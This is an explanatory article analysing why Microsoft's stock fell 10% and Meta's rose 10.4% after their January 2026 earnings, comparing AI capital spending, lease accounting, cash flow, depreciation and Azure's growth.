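# Why Microsoft's shares fell and Meta's rose after both raised AI spending in January 2026

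## What happened to the two stocks on January 28 and 29, 2026?

On Wednesday, January 28, 2026, Microsoft and Meta Platforms published their results for the last three months of 2025. Both had earned more than analysts forecast and had raised their spending on artificial intelligence (AI) by more than forecast. The next day, Microsoft's shares closed 10% lower and Meta's closed 10.4% higher. Microsoft's fall reduced the total value of its shares by $357 billion.

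Microsoft earns its money from software, mainly subscriptions to its Office programs, and from Azure, its cloud business, which rents computing power and AI models to customers. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and earns nearly all of its money by selling advertising on them. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, here mainly data centers, chips and servers. Microsoft reported $37.5 billion in capex for the quarter, while Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the whole of 2026.

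### Before the results

Large US companies usually publish results outside the stock exchanges' main session, which runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern time. On Wednesday, January 28, Microsoft closed at $481.63, according to Webull's *Microsoft's stock price fell sharply, the company's spending soared to a record* (2026). Meta closed at $668.73, a price calculated from the next day's figures in Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026).

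Traders already expected both shares to move. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. It costs more when traders expect a bigger swing, so option prices can be used to roughly forecast the swing's size. McDade, Greenberg and Marino-Nachison (2026) reported in *Big Tech Earnings Live*, Investopedia's live coverage, that options implied a move in either direction of close to 5% for Microsoft and 6% for Meta by the end of the week. Both shares moved well beyond that, and Microsoft moved twice as far as implied. An implied move is closer to a typical outcome than to a limit, but the size of the moves shows that both companies' results surprised traders.

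Analysts' recommendations did not foreshadow the split. In the live coverage's count of current ratings, 14 of the 15 analysts rating Microsoft and all 21 rating Meta advised buying the stock.

### The results

Reporters judge a company's results against the consensus estimate, the average of analysts' published forecasts. Several firms compile these averages from somewhat different sets of analysts, so the numbers vary. For Microsoft's adjusted earnings per share, GeekWire gave a consensus of $3.91 and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock declines after Azure cloud growth dips below 40%* (2026) gave $3.97. The estimates below all come from one firm, Visible Alpha, as reported in *Big Tech Earnings Live* for Microsoft and in Otto's *Microsoft and Meta earnings review and outlook* (2026) for Meta. The results come from the companies' announcements, Microsoft (2026) and Meta (2026).

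| October to December 2025 | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $81.3 billion | $59.9 billion |
| Consensus estimate for revenue | $80.3 billion | $58.4 billion |
| Revenue growth on a year earlier | 17% | 24% |
| Operating income | $38.3 billion | $24.7 billion |
| Operating income growth | 21% | 6% |
| Earnings per share | $4.14 (adjusted) | $8.88 (unadjusted) |
| Consensus estimate for earnings per share | $3.95 | $8.24 |

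Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. Earnings per share is the profit left after interest and tax, divided by the number of shares.

Microsoft published two figures for earnings per share. Under standard accounting rules it earned $5.16 a share, but $1.02 of that was a net gain on its investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and didn't come from selling software or computing power. The adjusted figure of $4.14 excludes that gain. Otto compares the $5.16 with a forecast of $3.87, which makes the quarter look like a far bigger surprise than it was. Meta doesn't publish adjusted earnings per share, so its $8.88 is the standard accounting figure.

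Both companies beat the consensus estimates for revenue and profit. Meta beat them by more, with revenue about 2.6% above consensus and earnings per share about 8% above, compared with about 1.2% and 5% for Microsoft. But Microsoft's operating income grew faster. Meta's costs had risen by 40% in a year, far faster than its revenue, so its operating income grew by only 6%. An investor looking only at the table might well have preferred Microsoft.

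### Wednesday evening

Shares continue to trade after the 4 p.m. close, in what brokers call extended trading. Few people take part, so a modest number of orders can cause wide price swings. *Big Tech Earnings Live* first reported Microsoft's share price at 4:12 p.m., when it was down about 5%. Meta's shares were up 5% at 4:30 p.m.

Each company then held an earnings call, a conference call on which executives present the results and answer analysts' questions. Calls matter to share prices largely because of guidance, a company's published forecast of its results or spending. Meta included its guidance in the announcement, so investors had the spending plan and a revenue forecast well above the consensus before its call began at 4:30 p.m. Microsoft's announcement contained no forecast, so investors had to wait for its call at 5:30 p.m.

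Meta's gain grew to 9% shortly after 5 p.m., during its executives' call with analysts. It peaked above 11% that evening, according to a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald, *Meta leans on improved ad business to fuel massive AI spending*. Analysts asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, several times what business he meant to build with AI, and he answered vaguely. Susan Li, the finance chief, spent much of her time on how AI was already improving the company's advertising. The gain settled at 7% later in the evening, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s stock surges on strong earnings, revenue and bullish guidance* (2026).

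Microsoft's shares were still down 5% when its earnings call opened. On the call, finance chief Amy Hood forecast revenue for the next quarter with a midpoint of $81.2 billion, almost exactly the analysts' figure of $81.19 billion. RTÉ's *Microsoft capital spending jumps, cloud revenue fails to impress*, a Reuters report, gave both revenue figures and put the evening's fall in the shares at 6.5%. Oninvest's *Microsoft increased spending on AI hardware to a new record*, citing Bloomberg, described a 7% drop that later narrowed to about 4%.

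About half of Microsoft's eventual fall came before Hood gave any guidance, so the early selling must have been a response to the quarter just ended, including the size of the capex and a slight slowing in Azure's growth. A disappointing forecast could only have added to the selling afterwards.

### Thursday

Trading before the 9:30 a.m. opening is as thin as trading after the close. At about 5:20 a.m. Eastern time, Meta was up 7.9% and Microsoft was down 6.4%, according to Reuters' *US stock index futures edge up as markets digest Big Tech earnings* (2026). The often-repeated 7.9% figure for Meta is this early-morning gain, not the previous evening's peak or the closing gain. By 8:34 a.m., Meta was up 8.9% and Microsoft was down 6.8% (Reuters, 2026).

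Microsoft's loss nearly doubled after the main session opened. At 11:15 a.m. the shares were down 12.3%, according to an Associated Press (AP) report carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Investors had had the results and guidance since the previous evening, so the number of people trading had changed far more than the information from the company. Meta's gain first shrank to 7.4%, according to RTTNews' *Meta Platforms Stock Rises 7%* (2026), then grew. At 1:05 p.m. Briefing.com listed Microsoft at $424.77, down 11.8%, and Meta at $730.33, up 9.2%.

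Microsoft recovered a little in the afternoon and closed at $433.50, down $48.13, or 10%, from Wednesday's close. Meta closed up 10.4%, according to AP's *After a day of sharp swings, Wall Street ends nearly where it began* (2026). That works out to about $738 a share. The S&P 500 lost only 0.1%, after falling as much as 1.5% during the day.

All of these percentages measure the change from Wednesday's 4 p.m. price. They differ because reporters checked the price at different times. The closing figures are the ones to compare because they come from the main session, when most investors trade.

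Microsoft's $357 billion loss in market value was the second-largest by any company in a single session up to that date, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026). The largest was the chipmaker Nvidia's $593 billion loss in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost AI model. Dollar records owe much to the size of today's companies, and the day ranks lower in percentage terms. GeekWire counted it as Microsoft's seventh-worst day since the company first sold shares to the public in 1986, and its steepest fall after an earnings report since July 2013, when it wrote off $900 million on its Surface RT tablets.

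The two stocks moved by nearly the same percentage in opposite directions, but the dollar amounts differed. Reuters' *Microsoft plunges, Meta rallies as investors demand AI payoffs* valued Microsoft at $3.2 trillion after the fall and Meta at $1.86 trillion after the rise. Meta's gain was therefore worth about $175 billion, half of what Microsoft lost. Microsoft's shares barely moved on Friday, so bargain hunters did not quickly reverse the fall.

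### How good results can lower a share price

A share entitles its owner to a slice of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. What a buyer will pay for it today depends on the profits the buyer expects in all the years ahead, with distant profits counting for less than near ones. A textbook formula puts this in its simplest form:

price = next year's payout per share ÷ (required yearly return − yearly growth of the payout)

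Investors in an invented company expect it to pay out $5 a share next year and to increase the payout by 5% a year, and they want a return of 8% a year for the risk of owning it. The share is worth $5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or about $167. The company then reports a good quarter, and investors raise their forecast of next year's payout to $5.20, but something else in the report persuades them that growth will be 4.5% a year instead of 5%. The share is now worth $5.20 ÷ (0.08 − 0.045), or about $149, a fall of 11% even though the company did better than expected. The formula exaggerates the effect because it applies the growth rate forever, but the direction is right, and real prices are sensitive to growth for the same reason.

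Microsoft beat the consensus earnings estimate by 19 cents a share, but its stock fell $48.13. Meta beat its estimate by 64 cents a share, and its stock rose about $70. One quarter's extra profit can't explain either move. Investors used the reports to revise their forecasts for later years, down for Microsoft and up for Meta.

Two other stocks that moved sharply on the same Thursday fit this account. Southwest Airlines shares rose 18.7%, according to AP, after the company reported a profit below forecasts but gave guidance for 2026 that was far above them. Shares of the software company ServiceNow fell 9.9%, even though it beat its profit forecast.

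The published consensus may also differ from what investors really expect. Analysts' forecasts often turn out too low, and traders who know this act on a higher figure of their own, called the whisper number. Earnings Whispers collects these figures, and its *Meta Platforms Beats* (2025) listed a consensus of $6.61 a share for Meta's October 2025 report, a whisper number of $7.21 and an actual result of $7.25. Meta therefore beat the consensus by 64 cents but the whisper number by only four cents.

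In January 2026, Microsoft beat its whisper number, the result traders unofficially expected, on profit but apparently missed it on Azure's growth. *Microsoft (MSFT) Q2 FY26 earnings results beat revenue and EPS expectations* (2026) gave a whisper number of $4.00 a share, and adjusted earnings were $4.14. For Azure's growth, GeekWire reported a whisper number of 39.4%, against an actual 38% at constant exchange rates. These figures call for caution because no one publishes an official whisper number and different traders may have different ones in mind. After a share has fallen, it is also easy to conclude that the hidden expectation must have been higher than the result.

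High starting prices also matter because investors have already paid for good news, so results that only match their hopes give them no reason to pay more. Briefing.com observed that the main stock indexes had been close to record highs before the reports, which left the largest companies "priced for perfection".

So a share can fall on good results. It is harder to explain why investors lowered their expectations of Microsoft and raised their expectations of Meta. Both companies beat earnings forecasts on the same evening, both exceeded forecasts for AI spending, and Microsoft's operating income was growing more than three times as fast as Meta's.

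## Were the two spending figures comparable?

The two figures were not comparable as reported. Microsoft's $37.5 billion was its spending in the last quarter of 2025, while Meta's $115 billion to $135 billion was a forecast for all of 2026. The two companies also define capital expenditure differently. On a shared definition, Microsoft spent 38% of its revenue on data centers, chips and other equipment in the last quarter of 2025, and Meta spent 37%. Meta had far more cash left over, but it planned to raise its capital expenditure to about half of its revenue in 2026.

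### A past quarter and a future year

Microsoft's capex rose 66% from $22.6 billion a year earlier. The comparable figure for Meta is the $22.1 billion it spent in the same three months, up 49% from $14.8 billion. Microsoft is the bigger company, so it is fairer to compare capex as a percentage of revenue. It was 46% at Microsoft and 37% at Meta, up from 32% and 31% a year earlier.

Meta spent $72.2 billion on capex in 2025, and its forecast for 2026 was 59% to 87% higher. After the results, analysts expected Meta's 2026 revenue to reach $250.7 billion, according to Otto. The middle of the capex forecast, $125 billion, is about half of that revenue, up from 36% in 2025.

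Microsoft gave no dollar forecast for a full year, but it was already spending faster than Meta. Its capex in the previous quarter was $34.9 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a research firm that follows the company. Including the latest quarter, Microsoft spent $72.4 billion in six months, about as much as Meta spent in all of 2025.

Share prices respond mainly to spending that investors did not expect, so the consensus estimates matter too. Oninvest gives Bloomberg's average for Microsoft, and the Miami Herald gives the one for Meta. RTÉ gives Visible Alpha's estimate for Microsoft's quarter, and *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) gives its estimate for Meta's year.

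| | Capex | Bloomberg consensus | Visible Alpha consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October to December 2025 | $37.5 billion | $36.2 billion (3% lower) | $34.3 billion (9% lower) |
| Meta, 2026 forecast (midpoint) | $125 billion | $110.6 billion (12% lower) | nearly $110 billion (12% lower) |

Meta's spending surprise was larger than Microsoft's by either firm's count. Even the bottom of Meta's range was above both estimates. If investors had simply marked down companies for spending more than expected, Meta's shares should have done worse than Microsoft's.

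Meta's figure was easier to revise because it was planned spending rather than spending already incurred. Meta (2026) revised it upwards with its second-quarter results, putting the year's capex at $130 billion to $145 billion.

### What each company counts as capex

A company can build a data center or rent one. Accounting rules treat some long leases, called finance leases, much like purchases made with borrowed money. The tenant records the building as an asset and the future rent as a debt. Each payment then covers some interest and repays some of the principal, the amount owed.

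Microsoft includes the full value of a leased asset in its capex when the lease begins. This added $6.7 billion in the December quarter, mainly for large data center sites, according to Converge Digest (2026), a trade publication citing the company's slides. Meta includes only the principal it repays on leases, which came to $754 million in the same quarter.

The two methods produce very different capex figures for the same lease. A hypothetical $1 billion data center, leased for 15 years at 4.3% interest, the average rate on Microsoft's finance leases, would cost about $92 million a year in rent. In the first year, $43 million of that would be interest and $49 million would be principal. Microsoft would count the full $1 billion as capex in the quarter when the lease began. Meta would count only the principal payments, starting with $49 million in the first year and increasing slightly each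 year until the total reached $1 billion.

Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to US regulators, gives the figures needed to restate its capex in Meta's terms. Microsoft paid $29.9 billion in cash for property and equipment and repaid $701 million of principal on finance leases, a total of $30.6 billion.

| October to December 2025 | Microsoft, as reported | Microsoft, on Meta's definition | Meta, as reported |
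|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $37.5 billion | $30.6 billion | $22.1 billion |
| Share of revenue | 46% | 38% | 37% |
| Growth on a year earlier | 66% | 88% | 49% |

The restatement nearly closes the gap in spending as a share of revenue, but it widens the gap in growth. Microsoft's new finance leases were worth about the same as a year earlier, while its cash payments for property and equipment nearly doubled, so leaving out most of the leases makes the increase look steeper. Investors had less reason to worry about the level of Microsoft's spending than the headline figure suggested, but more reason to worry about how fast it was growing.

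Restating Meta's spending by Microsoft's method would change the figure little, because Meta has used few finance leases. edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026), a table from the company's annual report, lists $8.2 billion of finance-lease assets at the end of 2025, up $2.8 billion in the year. Meta repaid $2.5 billion of lease principal that year, so the two methods give roughly the same total. Microsoft held $73.2 billion of property under finance leases, measured at cost.

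Both definitions leave out leases that a company has signed but that have not yet begun. Microsoft had $155.1 billion of these at the end of December, mostly for data centers. Meta had $182.9 billion three months later, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its next quarterly report. Some of these leases will never appear in capex, because operating leases, which are closer to ordinary renting, count as running costs. So does computing power rented from another firm's cloud. Meta relies more on operating leases, which cost it $2.8 billion in 2025, than on finance leases, which cost it $0.6 billion, according to edgar.tools' *Leases*. Capex therefore understates what both companies have committed to pay for computing, probably by more for Meta.

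### Where the cash went

Microsoft paid $29.9 billion of the $37.5 billion in cash during the quarter. Another $6.7 billion was for leased assets, on which it would pay rent in later years. The remaining $0.9 billion or so was probably for equipment that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for.

Cash from operations is the money a business brings in after paying its staff, suppliers and taxes. Free cash flow is what remains after the business also pays for property and equipment. Meta also subtracts principal payments on finance leases, but Microsoft does not.

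| October to December 2025 | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $35.8 billion | $36.2 billion |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | $29.9 billion | $21.4 billion |
| Principal repaid on finance leases | $0.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Free cash flow, as reported | $5.9 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Free cash flow, on Meta's definition | $5.2 billion | $14.1 billion |

The two companies generated almost the same amount of cash from operations, although Microsoft's revenue was more than a third larger. Microsoft spent 84% of that cash on property and equipment, while Meta spent 61%, including lease principal. That left free cash flow equal to 7% of revenue at Microsoft and 24% at Meta.

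Microsoft's free cash flow fell by more than three-quarters from $25.7 billion in the previous quarter. Part of that fall was seasonal, because Microsoft collects a great deal of money from customers between July and September. Its free cash flow had dropped from $19.3 billion to $6.5 billion over the same two quarters a year earlier. The latest figure was only 9% below that $6.5 billion.

The other part of the fall came from Microsoft's shift from leasing equipment to buying it. Its capex rose by 7% from the previous quarter, but the cash it paid for property and equipment rose by 54%, from $19.4 billion to $29.9 billion. Hood, the finance chief, attributed the lower free cash flow to this shift. A company that buys equipment outright pays for it sooner but has lower lease payments later.

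Neither company was short of money. Microsoft paid its shareholders $12.7 billion in dividends and share repurchases, more than twice its free cash flow for the quarter, and still held $89.5 billion in cash and short-term investments. Meta repurchased no shares and borrowed $29.9 billion. It ended the year with $81.6 billion in cash and securities and $58.7 billion of debt.

Meta's planned spending would probably erase its advantage in free cash flow. Its operations brought in $115.8 billion in cash in 2025. If they brought in the same amount in 2026, capex at the bottom of the forecast range would use up nearly all of it, and capex at the top would exceed it by about $19 billion. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Douglas Anmuth of JPMorgan asked whether free cash flow would be positive in 2026. Li, Meta's finance chief, replied that the business was in a strong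 position to support the investment with the cash it generated, but she gave no forecast figure. She had already told analysts that Meta might add outside financing and could eventually owe more than it held in cash.

### When the cost reaches profit

A company that buys a server deducts part of its cost from profit each year over the server's useful life, a charge called depreciation. Profit does not fall on the day of purchase because the company has exchanged cash for an asset of equal value.

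On its earnings call, Microsoft (2026) described roughly two-thirds of the quarter's capex as going to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every server. It depreciates this equipment over six years. The rest went to assets such as buildings, which Hood expected to support sales for 15 years and beyond. A rough calculation gives the yearly charge for the quarter's spending:

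- short-lived assets: $25 billion ÷ 6 years = $4.2 billion a year
- long-lived assets: $12.5 billion ÷ 15 years = $0.8 billion a year

The total charge against profit is $5 billion a year for six years, then $0.8 billion a year for nine more. The first year's charge is 13% of the $37.5 billion. That is $1.25 billion a quarter, about 3% of Microsoft's latest quarterly operating income.

One quarter's spending therefore reduces profit only slightly, but the depreciation charges accumulate. If Microsoft spent $37.5 billion every quarter, each year's purchases would add another $20 billion to annual depreciation. After six years, the charge on this equipment would be about $120 billion a year, equal to most of Microsoft's current operating income, which is $153 billion a year at the latest quarter's rate. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it leaves out the revenue that the equipment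 would earn.

Both companies' depreciation and amortization charges were already rising. Amortization is the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as patents. Microsoft's charge for depreciation, amortization and similar items was $9.2 billion in the quarter, up 62% from a year earlier, while its revenue rose 17%. Meta's charge for depreciation and amortization rose 21% to $5.4 billion. Each company's capex was about four times its charge, so both were adding assets far faster than they were depreciating existing ones. Meta also had $50.5 billion of unfinished construction on its books, up from $26.8 billion a year earlier. Depreciation on those projects starts only when they are ready for use.

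These charges depend on an estimate of how long equipment will last, which companies can change. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of certain servers and network equipment to 5.5 years and expected this to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion (Meta, 2025). The expected saving equals about 3.5% of Meta's 2025 operating income and required no change to the machines. If Microsoft's chips earned money for only four years, by contrast, the yearly charge in the example would rise from $5 billion to $7.1 billion. This is one reason analysts asked whether its customers' contracts would outlast the chips.

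The cost of AI equipment showed first in Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft Cloud, which combines Azure with online Office subscriptions and other services, had a gross margin of 67%, lower than a year earlier. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product, which for a cloud service include depreciation and electricity. Hood forecast a margin of about 65% for the next quarter. On revenue of $51.5 billion, a drop of two percentage points would reduce gross profit by about $1 billion a quarter.

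Pressure on margins was stronger in the division that contains Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, where the direct costs of providing services rose 44% while revenue rose 29%. Its gross margin fell from 63% to 59% in a year. Microsoft attributed the fall to AI investment and Azure's growing share of the division's sales, and said greater efficiency had partly offset them.

Microsoft's overall operating margin, the share of revenue left as operating income, still rose to 47%, because spending on research, sales and administration grew by only 5%. For the next quarter, Hood forecast that direct costs would grow by 22% to 23% and revenue by 15% to 17%, and that the operating margin would be slightly lower than a year earlier.

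Meta doesn't report a cloud margin, since it uses its data centers mainly for its own apps and advertising. But it did forecast total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion for 2026, 38% to 44% more than in 2025. It expected infrastructure costs, including depreciation and rented cloud capacity, to cause most of the increase. It also promised that operating income would still exceed the 2025 figure.

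### Why a forecast of lower capex did not reassure investors

Hood also told analysts that Microsoft's capex would fall in the next quarter. The shares were still lower the next morning than before she spoke, though her forecast should have helped if high spending was what worried investors.

Hood attributed the expected fall to normal variation in construction and the timing of finance leases, so investors had little reason to expect lower spending beyond that quarter. Microsoft counts a lease in full when it begins, so a $5 billion lease that starts on April 1 instead of March 31 moves $5 billion of capex into the next quarter without changing Microsoft's plans or eventual costs. Hood gave no figure for the fall and said the share of spending going to short-lived assets would stay about the same.

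Microsoft had also recently exceeded its own forecast, spending $34.9 billion on capex in the quarter that ended in September 2025 after predicting about $30 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft. Hood said at the time, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." In January the company still couldn't meet demand and expected the capacity shortage to last until at least the end of June, according to Fortune (2026). That shortage made Microsoft unlikely to stop building data centers.

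Depreciation on the $37.5 billion of purchases Microsoft had already made would continue for years, even if the company spent less the next quarter. Hood had also forecast a lower cloud margin on the same call.

Analysts raised their forecasts for Microsoft's annual capex despite the expected dip. Visible Alpha's consensus for the fiscal year ending in June 2026 rose 9%, from $97.7 billion before the results to $106.9 billion about three weeks later. These figures appear to count only cash payments, since Microsoft's capex including leases had already reached $72.4 billion by the end of December, halfway through that fiscal year.

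Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley told Hood on the call that he thought investors' doubts about the return on the investment were hurting the shares. Capex was growing faster than they had expected, he said, and Azure perhaps a little more slowly.

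## Why did Azure's 39% growth disappoint investors?

Investors had hoped that more chips would soon make Azure grow faster. Its revenue grew 39% in the last quarter of 2025, about as fast as analysts had forecast and faster than Microsoft had predicted, but slightly slower than the 40% of the quarter before. Microsoft expected no acceleration in the next quarter, although its capex had risen 66% in a year. Hood explained that Microsoft was keeping many of the new chips for its own products and researchers. Her explanation answered doubts about demand for Azure but raised doubts about whether those products earned enough to justify the chips.

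### Did Azure beat or miss its forecasts?

Microsoft reports Azure's revenue growth both in dollars and in constant currency, which removes the effect of exchange-rate changes. Those changes can raise the dollar value of foreign sales even if customers buy nothing extra. In the July to September quarter of 2025, Azure grew 40% in dollars and 39% in constant currency. In the October to December quarter, it grew 39% and 38%. Hood forecast constant-currency growth of 37% to 38% for January to March 2026.

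Analysts and reporters compared Azure's growth in the December quarter with several forecasts. Microsoft had predicted about 37% in constant currency on its October earnings call. The financial news site investingLive (2026) gave a constant-currency consensus of 38%. Stocktwits' *MSFT Stock Posts Worst Day In 6 Years, Drags Broader Market* cited Visible Alpha's consensus of 38.8%, and TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft performs slightly better than expected, but investors worry about AI returns* (2026) used the same figure.

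The claim that Azure missed expectations depends on the 39.4% figure, which GeekWire reported as the whisper number. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft suffers sharpest one-day stock fall since 2020* (2026) describes the same figure as the consensus compiled by StreetAccount, another firm that collects forecasts.

| Forecast | Growth expected | Growth it was compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's guidance | about 37% | 38% (constant currency) | 1 point above |
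| Consensus in investingLive | 38% | 38% (constant currency) | none |
| Visible Alpha consensus | 38.8% | 39% (dollars) | 0.2 points above |
| StreetAccount consensus in Tech Newsday | 39.4% | 39% (dollars) | 0.4 points below |
| Whisper number in GeekWire | 39.4% | 38% (constant currency) | 1.4 points below |

The 39.4% figure is probably a forecast of growth in dollars, so GeekWire's comparison seems to mix dollar growth with constant-currency growth and exaggerate the miss. In October, Hood had expected exchange rates to add two points to growth in the division that contains Azure. Adding one or two points to the constant-currency consensus of 38% gives 39% to 40%, which includes 39.4%. Exchange rates added only one point, and Microsoft said on the January call that currency had helped slightly less than expected, particularly in this division. Any shortfall against 39.4% may therefore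 have had more to do with exchange rates than with Azure.

Microsoft also rounds these growth rates to whole numbers, so 39% could mean anything from 38.5% to just under 39.5%. That range is too wide to confirm either a beat of 0.2 points or a miss of 0.4.

Clearly beating estimates might not have helped Microsoft's shares much. Three months earlier, Azure's 40% growth had exceeded Visible Alpha's estimate of about 38.4%, and the shares still fell 4.2% in extended trading, as Reuters reported. But the margin over Visible Alpha's estimate shrank from 1.6 points to 0.2, so traders used to larger surprises had some reason to be disappointed.

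Hood's forecast for Azure's growth in the next quarter was up to a percentage point higher than her previous one, and she warned that the quarter would be compared with a year-earlier period in which growth had sped up. If Azure again beat the forecast by a point, it would grow 38% to 39%, about the same as before. Otto found that analysts raised their estimates of Azure's revenue for the quarter by 1.4% after the results, which implied growth of 40%.

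### What one point of growth is worth

A point of growth is worth 1% of Azure's revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. Investors could not calculate that in January, because Microsoft published Azure's growth rate but not its sales, as The Star's *Microsoft reveals Azure cloud sales in reporting shift* (2026) noted when the company changed its practice that September. The later disclosures allow an estimate:

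- Azure's revenue from July 2025 to June 2026 was $101.9 billion, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026).
- Its revenue from April to June 2026 was $29.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure* (2026).
- Its revenue from July to September 2025 was about $22.4 billion. This follows from the $33.2 billion, up 48%, that Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, reported for the same months of 2026.

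Subtracting the second and third figures from the first leaves about $50 billion for the six months from October 2025 to March 2026. Azure was growing steadily, so the December quarter probably accounted for a little less than half, or about $24 billion. Since that was 39% more than a year earlier, the year-earlier figure was about $17.3 billion ($24 billion ÷ 1.39), and one percentage point of growth was worth about $0.17 billion. The true figure for January may be slightly higher, because Azure then included GitHub's cloud services and a few other products that Microsoft removed from its definition in September 2026.

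A miss of 0.4 percentage points in Azure's growth would have cost Microsoft about $70 million in revenue. Microsoft's market value fell by $357 billion, about 5,000 times as much.

Even a permanent loss of the revenue from one percentage point of Azure growth would explain little of the fall in Microsoft's market value. It would reduce revenue by about $0.7 billion a year. Azure's division had an operating margin of 42%, and Microsoft expected a tax rate of about 19%, so yearly profit would fall by about $0.23 billion. CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings* gives an adjusted profit of $30.9 billion for the quarter, equivalent to about $124 billion a year. Microsoft's market value before the results was about 29 times that yearly figure. At the same multiple, the lost profit would be worth about $7 billion, or 2% of the actual fall.

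A lower forecast of growth over many years has a much larger effect. If investors had expected Azure's revenue, then about $96 billion a year, to grow 30% a year for five years, and now expected 27%, their forecast for the fifth year would fall from $356 billion to $317 billion. With the same margin, tax rate and price relative to profit, the missing $39 billion would take about $390 billion off Microsoft's value at that point, or about $260 billion today when discounted at 8% a year. These growth rates are invented, but a similarly modest change in long-run expectations could account for most of the loss. A lower forecast of Azure's profit margin would also reduce Microsoft's value.

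Nobody publishes investors' long-run forecasts, so this revision is an inference from the size of the fall. The reaction to another part of Microsoft's guidance supports that inference. Hood forecast about $12.6 billion in revenue for the division that includes Windows and Xbox, and analysts had expected $13.7 billion, according to Tech Newsday. The $1.1 billion shortfall was more than the revenue from six percentage points of Azure growth. Yet analysts on the call asked Hood mainly about AI spending, computing capacity and OpenAI, where they expected Microsoft's future growth to come from.

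Azure's growth rate also mattered because it was one of the few public signs of what Microsoft was earning from its AI spending. Azure's percentage growth was slowing, but its year-over-year revenue gain had probably risen, from about $6.4 billion in the September quarter to $6.7 billion in the December quarter. Investors had no Azure sales figures to confirm this, and the rise was small compared with the growth in capex.

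### Who gets the chips

Weiss praised Microsoft's 24% growth in adjusted earnings per share as "spectacular" on the call. He then asked why investors should expect a good return on the capex, and how much Azure growth the new capacity would produce.

Hood replied that investors were wrong to compare capex directly with Azure's revenue. Microsoft did not have enough chips to meet demand, and Azure's customers were not first in line for them. She described the order in which the company allocates new chips, especially GPUs:

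1. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in the company's Office programs, and GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code.
2. Microsoft's own research and product development.
3. Azure's customers, who get the remainder.

Some of the capital spending also replaces old servers and network equipment, which adds little new capacity. Hood suggested treating the Azure forecast as an "allocated capacity guide", meaning a forecast of what Microsoft could deliver with the chips it had assigned to Azure. She said growth would have been "over 40" percent if the company had given Azure all the GPUs that came online between July and December.

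Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the policy on financial grounds. Microsoft's products differ in their profit margins and in how much money each customer brings in over time. He wanted to divide the scarce chips to build the most valuable mix of businesses, rather than maximize one of them. He also counted computing power as a research expense, since Microsoft's developers need it to build new products.

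If Hood was right, customers wanted more capacity than Azure had, so its growth was a poor measure of demand. Growth depended on how quickly Microsoft could install chips and how many it kept for its own use. Even the December quarter's small beat came from added supply. Microsoft had found ways to run its data centers more efficiently and moved some of the capacity this freed to Azure, which sold it before the quarter ended.

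Azure's later growth fits this explanation. It rose as Microsoft opened data centers, 88 of them in the year to June 2026, and reached 48% in the September 2026 quarter. If demand had been the limit, more capacity would not have sped up growth. Investors didn't have this evidence in January and had to rely largely on Hood's word and the backlog of signed contracts, 45% of which came from OpenAI.

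Hood's "over 40" was less reassuring than it sounded, because she gave no upper figure and didn't specify whether she meant growth in dollars or in constant currency. Gerut (2026), in *Microsoft demand backlog doubles to $625 billion thanks to OpenAI*, paraphrased it as growth "well above" 39%, but the extra growth could have been as little as one or two points, worth $0.2 billion to $0.35 billion a quarter. That is little revenue for two quarters' worth of new GPUs, so either Azure had already received most of them or the true figure was well over 40%.

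A shortage is also a problem in itself, because a company can't earn revenue on capacity it doesn't have. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research, who recommended buying the shares, called it an "execution issue" and wanted Microsoft to build data centers faster. On the call, Karl Keirstead of the bank UBS asked how much capacity would arrive in the coming quarters, regardless of who would use it. Microsoft had added enough data center capacity in the December quarter to use nearly one gigawatt of electric power. Hood gave no figure for the quarters ahead, saying only that the company was adding capacity as fast as it could and that its largest sites would take several years to complete. Investors therefore couldn't calculate when Azure's growth might pick up.

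### Did Copilot earn its place in the queue?

Hood's reply meant that Microsoft had to justify its use of chips partly through Copilot's results. If Microsoft holds back chips that Azure's customers would pay to use, its own products need to earn at least as much from those chips, now or later.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a paid assistant, had 15 million paid seats, or individual subscriptions. That was only about 3% of the more than 450 million paid seats that companies and other organizations held for Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes the Office programs. Directions on Microsoft pointed out that Microsoft had disclosed no sales figure for Copilot as of October, and Microsoft gave none on the January call.

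At the $30 monthly list price Microsoft set when it launched Copilot in 2023, 15 million seats would bring in at most about $5.4 billion a year, or $1.35 billion a quarter. That quarterly revenue is equivalent to as much as eight points of Azure growth. If moving every new GPU to Azure would have added only two points, Copilot looks like the better use of the chips.

However, this comparison favors Copilot. Large customers often negotiate discounts. Copilot's revenue also comes from all the seats sold since its launch and may depend on older chips, while Hood's hypothetical covered only the GPUs that came online in six months. Microsoft didn't disclose how many of the new GPUs went to Copilot and how many to research.

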